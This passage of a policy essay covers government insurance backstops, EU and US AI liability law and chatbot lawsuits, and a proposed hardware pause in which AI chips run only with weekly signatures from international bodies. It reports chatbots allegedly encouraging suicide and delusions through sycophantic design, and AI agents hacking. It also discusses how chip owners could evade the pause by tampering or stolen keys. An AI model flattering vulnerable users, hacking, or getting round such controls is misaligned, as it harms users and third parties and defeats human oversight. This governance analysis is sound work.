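If no private insurer will sell enough cover, a government can promise to pay for losses above a certain level. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that it should do this before a catastrophe, while it can still set conditions, such as better security, information about models, or a premium paid by developers. The promise would also stop private insurers from suddenly withdrawing after a bad year, because they would know the most they could lose. Hindustan Times reports that some industry officials also want a government backstop.

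Weil's objection to caps also applies to a government backstop, since a developer has less reason to prevent losses that the taxpayer will cover. But taxpayers might have to pay even if the government promised nothing. After a disaster costing $200 billion, the government would face great pressure to help the victims, and it would have collected no premiums and set no conditions beforehand. A backstop that charges for the risk would be better than that.

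It is difficult to decide how much to charge. If the government covered losses between $15 billion and $200 billion, a 0.1% chance of the full loss each year would justify a yearly premium of $185 million, and a 1% chance would justify $1.85 billion. Officials would face the same disagreement about the probability as private insurers, and developers would lobby for the lower figure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that the nuclear scheme has made a modest profit for the American government. This is weak evidence that the government charged enough, because no accident has come close to the layer of losses it might have to cover.

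Trout's other proposal, to charge developers a fee based partly on a survey of experts, would at least make the estimate public. The fee would also have to vary with the danger of each model. If every developer paid the same amount, a careful developer would pay for a careless one's risks and save nothing by making its own model safer.

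## Liability law in force and under debate

Developers have little reason to fear liability, or to insure against it, unless someone can bring a claim. As of December 2026, who can bring one depends heavily on where the harm occurs. The European Union has a new product liability law that expressly covers AI. Americans mostly rely on state tort law, which judges have only begun to apply to chatbots. Legislators there are considering some bills that would strengthen victims' claims and others that would remove them.

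### The European directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm only if the product is defective, so it is milder than a rule that makes them liable for any harm their products cause. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) adds that judges will consider an AI product's ability to keep learning after its release.

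Software counts as a product even if it runs in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026). A developer cannot avoid liability by arguing that a defect arose after release if the defect came from the developer's own update or its failure to supply a necessary safety update. The developer's liability is also not reduced if a hacker exploited the defect.

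Claimants often struggle because the manufacturer holds the evidence. Suppose a chatbot advises a patient to stop taking her medication and she has a breakdown. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm, so she can sue. If her chat log makes the claim plausible, the judge can order the developer to hand over relevant test results in a form she can understand. *Defective By Design* (Cutajar, 2026) notes that disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and that courts may restrict access to trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court will presume the chatbot was defective unless the developer proves otherwise. But a developer that never ran a test has no results to hand over, so the directive does not remove the incentive to avoid learning about dangers.

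Manufacturers also keep a "development risks" defence, which protects them if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that member states may depart from this defence only under tight conditions. A developer may therefore escape liability for failures that nobody could have predicted, which Weil says negligence law cannot cover. The defence should be weaker for a model that the developer keeps updating, because the directive treats the model as still under the manufacturer's control and takes into account knowledge that emerges during that time.

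The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, though a company that builds such software into a commercial product may be liable for that product. The exemption applies however dangerous the software is, so volunteers could publish a model that helps people make weapons and owe nothing under the directive, while a company that sold a faulty diet app would have to pay for the illnesses it caused. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a hotel chain that lost its booking database to an AI agent would have to rely on national law.

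A directive takes effect through national laws, which every member state had to pass by 9 December. In June only Hungary had done so, and ten other countries had published drafts, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Five days before the deadline, Ireland had not published a draft, although its government had said it would be on time. Until a country passes its law, a claimant there generally cannot use the directive against a private company. Models already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantial update can bring them under the new ones. The old rules will probably not protect developers for long, because they update their main models often.

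The EU had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to make it easier to obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and to prove that carelessness had caused the harm. In its work programme for 2025, the Commission said it saw no foreseeable agreement on the proposal, and it formally withdrew the proposal later that year. In *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, Micallef Grimaud (2026) connects the withdrawal with European worries about over-regulation, which followed the American turn towards deregulation. Businesses probably lost most from the withdrawal, since they could have used this directive but cannot use the new one.

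Britain may follow the EU in extending strict product liability to software and AI. Its Law Commission proposed the change in October 2026, and its final report is due in late 2027.

### American chatbot cases

American product liability law covers products but not services, so chatbot companies have argued that they provide a service. The first major ruling on this question came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide after conversations with a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google in 2024. She alleged that Character.AI neither alerted her nor offered help when her son expressed suicidal thoughts.

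In May 2025 a federal judge let the product claims continue and declined to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Lawyers disagree about how much this settled. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) states that the court found the chatbot to be a product, but Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, says the question is still open. Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026* helps explain the disagreement. It reports that the judge let Garcia sue over design features, such as the lack of age checks, as parts of a product, but treated the ideas the chatbot expressed as closer to a service.

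That distinction could matter for more dangerous models. If a model explains how to make a pathogen, the harm comes from its words, and a claimant would have to argue that the real defect was a missing filter. The *Garcia* ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, and the case settled in January 2026 before reaching a jury.

OpenAI now faces a larger group of twelve lawsuits, which a San Francisco court coordinated in February 2026. They blame ChatGPT for suicides, delusions and other psychological harm. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the claimants' summary of eight of them. Five concern deaths, including those of two teenagers aged 16 and 17. Four rely partly on a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, since breaking a criminal law can count as negligence. The claimants also allege a "sycophantic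 design", meaning that OpenAI built ChatGPT to please its users even when they were vulnerable.

OpenAI's court filings describe ChatGPT as a "software based service". The company may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that generally protects online companies from liability for what other people post. That defence looks weak, because a chatbot generates its own answers, and judges in social media cases have let claimants sue over a company's design choices. The coordinated cases were still pending in November 2026.

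Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT allegedly told him that she was spying on him. Her estate sued in state court and his in federal court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 the federal judge let his estate's case continue alongside hers. The judge reasoned that whether ChatGPT's design caused the suicide is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused the murder. Her estate's case may turn out to be the more important, because most victims of an AI catastrophe would, like Adams, not be the user.

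Even a strong claim is worth little if the defendant cannot pay. Character.AI, which investors valued at $1 billion in 2023, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. It put its assets and liabilities at $50 million to $100 million each, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*, and hopes to resolve all legal claims against it through the bankruptcy. It was also losing $8 million to $9 million a month, largely on computing power and staff. Families who had also sued Google had a defendant that could pay. Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) lists Colorado, Florida, Texas and New York among the states where families settled with the two companies.

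### American bills

Legislators could settle by statute what the courts have left open. Of the measures in the table, only California's SB 813 has become law.

| Measure | Effect on claims | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (US Senate) | Creates a federal right to sue AI developers and deployers | Introduced September 2025; at the same stage in August 2026 |
| Trump America AI Act (Senator Blackburn) | Adds federal liability and repeals Section 230 | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
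| AI Agent Accountability Act (US Senate) | Makes operators and developers liable for hacking by agents | Introduced around 1 October 2026 |
| House Democrat's draft | Makes it easier to sue developers | Draft, 7 October 2026 |
| New Jersey A5607 | Makes chatbot providers liable for any injury to a user | In Assembly Appropriations Committee, November 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Removes most claims for the largest harms | Returned to Assignments Committee, May 2026 |
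| RISE Act (US Senate) | Removes many claims over AI that professionals use | In committee, June 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Lets courts consider safety audits as evidence | Signed September 2026; in force from January 2027 |

PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* and PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* track the two oldest federal bills. These bills and the AI Agent Accountability Act will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

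The AI LEAD Act, by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let victims sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a product that was defective and unreasonably dangerous. A deployer would be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, but according to the National Law Review, the deployer could ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and solvent. That option would help a small company that rents out a large developer's model. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* summary, courts also could not enforce contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, which might include terms like Docker's.

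The act would also cover harm from before Congress passed it, as long as the victim sued afterwards. That would help people already harmed, but it could not make a developer more careful about a model released years ago, and it may be unfair to punish a company under a rule that didn't exist when it acted.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill would cover financial loss and psychological anguish as well as physical injury. Stone (2026), in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*, writes that claimants would not have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed if a design was "manifestly unreasonable". This would help claimants, because few could show a court how a developer should have trained a safer model. If a developer and a deployer both contributed to the harm, they would be jointly and severally liable.

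Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy wrote the AI Agent Accountability Act after the Hugging Face break-in. According to MeriTalk, the bill would extend parts of the main federal hacking law to anyone who knowingly runs an AI agent that recklessly causes damage by hacking. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI knew that its agents could hack, so the dispute would be over whether its safeguards were reasonable.

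Hawley argued at a Senate hearing on 30 September that a company whose faulty product hurts people has to pay (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). His bill with Murphy is milder, since a developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing. Its criminal penalties could still deter executives whose company could never pay for a disaster, and Murphy has said he wants them to face prison. President Trump opposes new restrictions on AI because he thinks they could hold back American technology.

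A week after the hearing, a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026).

New Jersey's A5607 is much stricter. It would make a provider liable for any injury to a user from using its chatbot, even if the provider took all reasonable care. Current New Jersey law requires a defect, and a manufacturer can defend its design by showing that no practical alternative existed. Legal 500's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots As Products* (2026) notes that A5607 does not expressly require a defect or preserve that defence. Read literally, the bill might make a cookery website compensate a user who burned a hand while following a sound recipe from its chatbot. A judge might reject such a claim, but the website would still have to pay a lawyer. The rule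 covers only injuries to users, so a family like Suzanne Adams's would have to rely on ordinary tort law.

### Protection in exchange for disclosure or audits

Some legislators would protect developers from lawsuits if the developers publish information about their models. The most controversial example is Illinois SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. It would protect frontier model developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm would have to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI that, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

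The developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and then publish a summary of its test results. It would lose the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, but not if it was merely careless.

OpenAI supported the bill as a step towards a consistent safety framework across the states. The exchange can also be defended on economic grounds, because liability deters least when the damages would be more than any developer could pay. In such cases, the public might gain more from information before a catastrophe than from the right to sue after it. Protection from liability might also make developers less afraid to look for dangers, though their records could still help to prove recklessness.

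Exchanging liability protection for publication is worthwhile only if publication makes models safer. SB 3444 required only a high-level summary of the developer's procedures and let the developer redact trade secrets. Nobody outside the company would have to judge whether the procedures were adequate. Suppose a careless developer with $10 billion to lose faces a 1% chance of a critical harm large enough to bankrupt it. Its expected liability is $100 million, which it could eliminate by publishing two documents. The threshold also means that a careless developer would owe full damages for an attack that caused $990 million of property damage but nothing for one that caused $1 billion.

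Anthropic opposed SB 3444, telling CBS News that transparency laws should not be a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (*Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*). In May 2026 the Illinois Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). In July the state enacted a different law, which requires annual audits by outside bodies. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

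Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would give developers narrower protection on stricter conditions. It would cover errors by AI that licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use when they serve clients. U.S. Congress' *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) would require the developer to publish two documents, one describing the model's training data, test results and limitations, and the other containing the instructions that shape its behaviour, including any that users cannot normally see. The developer could withhold only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to give a written reason each time. It would have 30 days after discovering a serious new fault to update the documents, or become liable for later harm that resulted from the delay. Under this bill too, a reckless developer would lose the protection.

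Lummis argues that uncertain liability discourages investment in professional AI, and that a trained professional can judge when to rely on a tool if its maker explains its limits. This is reasonable for a lawyer who can look up every case that an AI cites, but less convincing for a doctor whose software misses a tumour too faint for a human to see. The patient couldn't sue the developer unless it had been reckless, and would receive nothing if the doctor had not been careless in trusting a tool with a good record.

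California's SB 813 originally offered developers more protection from liability than the version that became law. According to Pillsbury, the 2025 bill would have let the Attorney General choose private bodies to certify AI systems, and certification would have given developers a defence against certain claims. Developers would have had strong reasons both to seek certification and to look for the most lenient certifier.

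Under the final version, California must set up a system by 2028 for approving expert auditors, but no developer has to hire one. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the key clause, which makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A jury can therefore give a careful developer credit for a good audit and disregard a bad one. However, a developer expecting poor results can avoid an audit, a weakness the Illinois law addresses by making audits compulsory. California's auditors may also take money from the companies they assess, though the payment must not depend on the result.

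### Would federal law remove state claims?

No federal AI law has yet removed state tort claims against developers. If Congress passes an AI law, its wording will determine whether those claims are preserved.

The RISE Act would expressly override state claims, except those such as fraud, against developers that met its conditions. The AI LEAD Act would replace state law only where the two conflicted, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Blackburn's draft would preserve any "generally applicable law, such as a body of common law", so an ordinary negligence claim should survive. PYMNTS describes a much broader 2025 proposal to stop states from imposing legal obstacles on AI, including liability. The Senate removed it from that year's budget bill.

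Stan reports that the Senate draft of September 2026 would create a duty of care, let the federal government block models, and override state AI laws. If the override covered only statutes about AI, New Jersey could not enforce A5607, but a bereaved parent could still sue under ordinary tort law.

The Supreme Court has read similar clauses differently. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), it held that a federal ban on state boat-safety laws and regulations did not prevent a lawsuit over an unguarded propeller. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that a ban on additional state "requirements" for medical devices blocked negligence and strict liability claims over a burst catheter. A single word in an AI bill could therefore decide whether victims can sue.

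SB 3444 would have raised the opposite problem, because its protection would have ended once the federal government adopted overlapping rules. A developer in Illinois could have lost that protection because Congress had passed a transparency law that did not address liability.

### Pure risk, foreign victims and governments

Most of these laws apply only after an injury or loss, so a developer is not liable for risk alone. In *De Leon v. DraftKings* (2025), a federal judge dismissed claims over gambling addiction because New York law requires a physical injury in product liability cases. The Hawley–Murphy bill is a partial exception because it would let federal and state attorneys general sue to stop attempted hacking, but it would not cover models that are dangerous in other ways.

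Victims abroad often have nowhere convenient to sue. The European directive partly solves this by letting Europeans claim against the importer or authorised representative of a foreign manufacturer, but it does not help someone in Kenya or India. American courts can also refuse to hear foreign victims' cases. After gas from a Union Carbide subsidiary's plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, American judges dismissed the victims' lawsuits, saying they belonged in India, although the parent company was American. American courts might do the same if an American model caused a disaster in a poorer country.

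Governments are even harder to sue. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), an American in Maryland alleged that the Ethiopian government had infected his computer with spyware. A federal appeals court dismissed the case because he relied on an exception to foreign states' immunity that applies only if the entire wrong takes place in the United States. A lawsuit over an attack by a foreign army's AI agents would probably fail for the same reason.

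American military contractors also have some protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers known to the contractor but not to the government. A developer that built a model to the Pentagon's specifications could try the same defence, which partly supports Buterin's fear that governments will exempt the companies that work most closely with their armed forces.

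## A pause built into AI chips

Governments could carry out Buterin's soft pause, a 90–99% cut in the world's AI computing power, by ordering data centres to close. They could prepare by registering AI hardware and checking where it is. Buterin thinks closing data centres by law would invite exemptions for armies, so his more advanced version builds the control into the chips.

### The weekly signature

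Every industrial AI chip would contain a small trusted module that can stop the rest of the chip and that the owner cannot reprogram. Once a week, three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, would each sign a short message such as "AI chips may run until midnight on 14 March." Data centres would download the message and pass it to their chips. If the module found three valid signatures, the chip would run for another week. Any one body could start a pause by refusing to sign, and every chip with a module would stop within a week.

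Each body signs digitally, using a private key, which is a very large secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with the message to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature came from that private key and belongs to exactly that message, but cannot use the public key to sign anything. The module therefore stores only the three public keys, which a thief could not use to forge a signature. If a data centre changed the date on a message from "14 March" to "14 April", the check would fail. Without a date, one message would work forever. The module also needs a clock that the owner cannot turn back.

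The message contains no serial number, so it works on every chip in the world. A body that wanted to keep one army's data centres running would have to sign a message that could keep everyone else's running too. But the three bodies could still sign in secret and give the message only to that army, which would have good reason not to share it.

Buterin suggests an optional safeguard that would prevent secret exemptions. The module could demand a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The proof would show that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that many computers copy and nobody can easily alter. Anyone could then copy the signatures from there. Without this safeguard, the rule against exemptions holds only as long as at least one of the three bodies refuses to join a secret deal.

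A government could also exempt its army by ordering chips made without the module. Buterin expects random inspections to catch this, but military data centres are probably the least likely to admit inspectors. So the shared message prevents exemptions only for chips that have the module.

A shared message has other advantages. The signers learn nothing from it about who owns a chip or what it is computing. A data centre with no internet connection could receive the message on a memory stick. Smuggled chips would stop along with the rest, even if nobody knew where they were.

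### Three signatures or two

Since the chips need all three signatures, any one body can stop the world's industrial AI hardware, and all three must agree before it starts again. Buterin intends a pause of one to two years, but the mechanism he describes does not enforce that limit. Designers could add a limit by letting the chips run without signatures after they had been stopped for two years.

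One body could also stop the chips by accident. Suppose each body fails to sign in 0.1% of weeks, or about one week in 19 years, because of a cyberattack, a strike or a lost key. Three bodies signing weekly must produce 156 signatures a year, so the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.999^156, or about 14%. Over five years, an accidental halt would be more likely than not. With five bodies, the yearly chance would be about 23%.

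If any two of the three signatures were enough, an accidental halt would require two bodies to miss the same week. The chance of that is about 3 × 0.001² a week, or 0.02% a year. But a deliberate pause would also require two bodies to agree, which might take months in a crisis, especially if their member governments were competing over AI.

Designers could also keep the three-of-three rule and let each message run the chips for two weeks. The chips would then stop only if signatures were missing two weeks in a row, which has about a 0.05% chance in a year if the misses are independent. However, a body that had lost its key, or that a court had forbidden to sign, would probably miss the second week too, so the true figure would be higher. The change would also delay the start of a deliberate pause by a week.

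| Rule | Bodies needed to start a pause | Chance of an accidental halt in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Three of three | One | 14% |
| Three of three, with a spare week | One | 0.05% |
| Two of three | Two | 0.02% |

Buterin seems right that an unused pause would, on average, do developers little harm. Even if every missed signature stopped the chips for a week, the expected loss under the strictest rule would be about 0.3% of a year's computing. But the whole loss would come at once and affect every bank, laboratory and hospital that relied on those chips. A three-of-three rule without spare time is therefore hard to defend.

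### Waiting for new chips

Nobody can add a hardware module to a chip that is already in a data centre, so the scheme would start with new chips only. How soon it could cut computing by 90% depends on how fast the new chips outnumber the old ones.

Suppose the world's total AI computing power grows by a factor of g each year and nobody retires old chips. After t years, the old chips make up 1/g^t of the total, so the share with the module is

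Covered share = 1 − 1/g^t

If g is 2.5, this share reaches 90% after about 2.5 years and 99% after about five. The table shows the result for other growth rates.

| Yearly growth in total computing power | Years until 90% has the module | Years until 99% has the module |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 2.5 times | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 3.3 times | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 4 times | 1.7 | 3.3 |

Retiring old chips would raise coverage a little faster. If owners scrapped 15% of the old chips each year and total computing still grew 2.5-fold each year, coverage would reach 90% after 2.1 years and 99% after 4.3. A rush to buy chips before the rule took effect would slow the rise in coverage.

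Fast growth in computing power helps the scheme by raising the share that has the module, but that share can overstate how much a pause would limit developers. When 99% of computing power has the module, the other 1% is everything that existed when the rule began, minus any chips owners have scrapped. Developers who bought enough of these old chips could still train any model during a pause that they could have trained on the day the rule began, and better algorithms would let them train more capable ones.

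The years in the table also start only when the first chips with the module leave the factory. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports location checks on chips, says that building even those checks into tamper-proof hardware would probably take significant further research. If governments agreed on the module in 2027 and manufacturers needed two years to design and test it, governments could cut computing by 90% from the middle of 2031, assuming growth of 2.5 times a year. Buterin wrote in January 2025 about a world in which superintelligence might be five years away. On that timetable, his pause would come too late unless chipmakers began designing the module well before governments agreed to require it.

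### Location checks and licences

By late 2026, nobody had used anything like the weekly signature. Companies and legislators had concentrated on finding out where chips are, mainly to stop smugglers from taking them to China.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the usual way to check where a chip is. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If a chip that should be in Kuala Lumpur answers a server there within two milliseconds, it is at most 300 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shanghai, because the round trip would take about 25 milliseconds. A slow reply proves less, since a busy network can also delay a reply from a nearby chip. GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of a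 data centre, and they are easy to fake.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, estimates that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to distinguish between neighbouring data centres.

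In December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described an optional tool from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that estimates a chip's location from these delays. Nvidia released the tool in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence, and Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) notes that it is free. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a read-only program on the customer's servers collects data from the chips and sends it to Nvidia. On the two newest generations of chips, the tool can also prove that the hardware is genuine.

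Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would make its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States, but gave no start date (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the company has not disclosed any penalties, and the tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far. By comparison, Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites an estimate that smugglers took about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 alone.

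A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without moving any hardware. The US Commerce Department introduced separate rules on remote access in November 2026.

### The Chip Security Act

American legislators want to require location checks by law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and four House members from both parties introduced a matching bill a few days later, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). The original bill would have required the checks within 180 days, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

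The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a softer version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips. Signals between chips and servers would qualify, as would inspections of the buyer's premises. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says inspections could cover data centres with no internet connection. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the committee's version would not require tracking technology or remote shutdown. That version would also let the Commerce Secretary waive some of the rules if they threatened American competitiveness.

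In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, notes that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. In November, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) had described passage as less certain, because the parties disagreed about military spending and Iran. The act will probably become law.

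The industry had fought it on technical grounds. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia staff privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond when journalists asked about it. But the association's objection was already doubtful, since Reuters had reported in 2025 that Google tracks the location of its own AI chips. Nvidia's announcement in November weakened the objection further.

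The act would do little to prepare for a pause. It applies only to exported chips, so it would not affect the huge data centres inside the United States. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), the act would let officials find a diverted chip but not switch it off. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to have a licence to operate and to verify that licence before connecting.

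### Shared signatures and individual licences

Foster's plan would be closer to Buterin's if the licences expired and officials renewed them chip by chip. The important difference is that officials could choose whose licences to renew. They could renew a hospital's licence and refuse a developer's, which would make a pause much less disruptive, but they could just as easily renew their own army's and refuse a rival country's.

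Some researchers want to go further, with flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A secure processor next to the AI chip would check the chip's activity against rules that the parties could update, such as a maximum size for training runs. A pause could then stop the training of new models and leave existing ones running. But the processor would have to distinguish training from everyday use, which is much harder than checking three signatures.

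| Mechanism | Can it stop a chip? | Can officials favour some users? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly shared signature | Yes | Only by supplying chips without the module, if signatures must be public | Proposal |
| Time-limited licence for each chip | Yes | Yes | Foster plans a licensing bill for 2027 |
| Location check | No | Not by itself | Nvidia offers software; Chip Security Act not yet law |
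| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantee | Yes, for chosen uses | Yes, by changing the rules | Research proposal |

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a draft treaty without the switch. It relies on finding existing chips, tracking new ones and monitoring how owners use them.

### Hospitals and other essential users

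During a pause, a hospital that uses an AI model in a data centre to read scans would lose access to it, like every other user. Buterin's target of a 90–99% cut would leave some computing available, because consumer devices and old chips would keep working. If hospitals, emergency services and electricity grids together used 2% of the world's AI computing, governments could move them to hardware without the module before a pause and still achieve a 90% cut, but not a 99% cut. An official would then have to decide who counted as essential and make sure that nobody resold the spare capacity to AI developers. In practice this would be an exemption, though a smaller and more visible one than one for an army.

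Essential users could also keep enough staff and older equipment to manage without AI, just as they prepare for power cuts. This will become harder the longer they rely on AI. The three bodies might then hesitate to withhold a signature even when they had good reason to, because the pause would directly cause deaths, while the catastrophe it was meant to prevent would still be uncertain.

### Stolen keys and altered chips

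A thief who copied a body's private key could keep the chips running during a pause, but could not stop them, since the body could still sign. If one body withheld its signature under the three-of-three rule, anyone with a copy of its key could supply it. A two-of-three rule is no safer in this respect, because if two bodies withheld their signatures and the third kept signing, a key stolen from either of the two would be enough to end the pause.

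If signatures had to appear on a blockchain, everyone would see the forgery, but the chips would accept it until somebody replaced the key. Deciding who should be able to replace it is difficult. If the other two bodies could, they could also remove a body that wanted a pause. If only the body itself could, using a backup key, a thief might steal the backup as well, and a fire that destroyed both keys would stop the world's AI chips. Each body could reduce these risks by dividing its key among several officials in different countries, so that no single theft or accident could compromise or destroy it.

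Owners might also tamper with the module. They would have the chips for years, and a large developer could spend a lot on the problem. The Foundation for American Innovation concedes that software location checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that a smuggler equipping a large data centre would have to fool many thousands of chips. A developer trying to evade a pause would face the same difficulty, because altering a few chips would hardly matter. But a cheap method that worked on every chip would defeat the scheme.

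An altered chip would also behave normally until the pause began, so its owner could prepare in secret. Inspectors could look for such chips by cutting a sample off from the weekly message and checking that they stopped. The inspectors would have to arrive without warning, because an owner who knew the date could move the evidence first. Rehman (2026) makes this point in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* about the American bill, which mentions only "periodic" inspections. Rehman says she has no legal training, but the objection is sound, and it is stronger for a module that may not be needed for years.

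### Chipmakers that refuse

American companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Google design most of the best AI chips, so the United States could put the module into much of the world's new hardware without waiting for a treaty. This would not cover chips that Chinese companies design and make for themselves.

If a fraction u of new computing power never gets the module, the covered share can never rise above 1 − u. With total computing power growing 2.5 times a year and 5% of new computing power lacking the module, it would take 3.2 years instead of 2.5 to cover 90%, and coverage would never reach 99%. If 10% lacked it, coverage would never reach 90%. The chips without the module might also all belong to one country, which could carry on while everyone else stopped.

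China already distrusts American hardware. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that the company's H20 chips could be tracked and shut down remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denies that its chips contain backdoors. Buterin's module would openly allow the remote shutdown that China complained about, though three international bodies would control it instead of an American company. China would probably want to inspect the design for a hidden fourth key, which would require chipmakers to reveal some of their secrets.

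Export controls make the problem worse because fewer chips in Chinese data centres would come from companies that the United States can order to install a module. Eastland reports that Nvidia has stopped selling H200 chips, the most advanced it was allowed to ship to China, and that Congress may ban sales of the next generation there for at least 18 months. Buterin prefers a limit that binds everyone equally to one that assumes "our side" is safe. For his scheme to bind everyone, China would have to require the module in its own chips, so the scheme depends on international agreement more than is apparent from its technical design.

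### Industrial and consumer hardware

Buterin wants to exempt laptops and other consumer devices. He thinks people would resist extending the scheme to these devices because going online every week for a signature would be a nuisance. That seems plausible for a laptop, but less so for a gaming card, which plugs into a computer that is nearly always online.

Lawmakers would need a definition of AI chips that buyers could not easily get around. If they set a speed threshold, a company could buy large numbers of slower gaming cards instead. If consumer chips became 35% faster each year, a gaming card with a quarter of the permitted speed would also pass the threshold in less than five years, and millions of players would need a weekly signature. If officials kept raising the threshold to prevent this, the amount of computing power outside the scheme would grow every year.

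Lawmakers might do better to base the rule on how chips connect to each other. Large training runs normally use thousands of chips that exchange data very quickly, which gaming doesn't require. A rule based on these connections would exempt gaming cards for longer, but it would fail if researchers learned to train powerful models over slower connections. Lawmakers could also apply the rule to buildings, and require the module in any data centre that uses more than a certain amount of electricity. That would cover a warehouse full of gaming cards, but only if inspectors found it, and someone would have to fit the module to chips made without one.

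## How much time a cut in computing power buys

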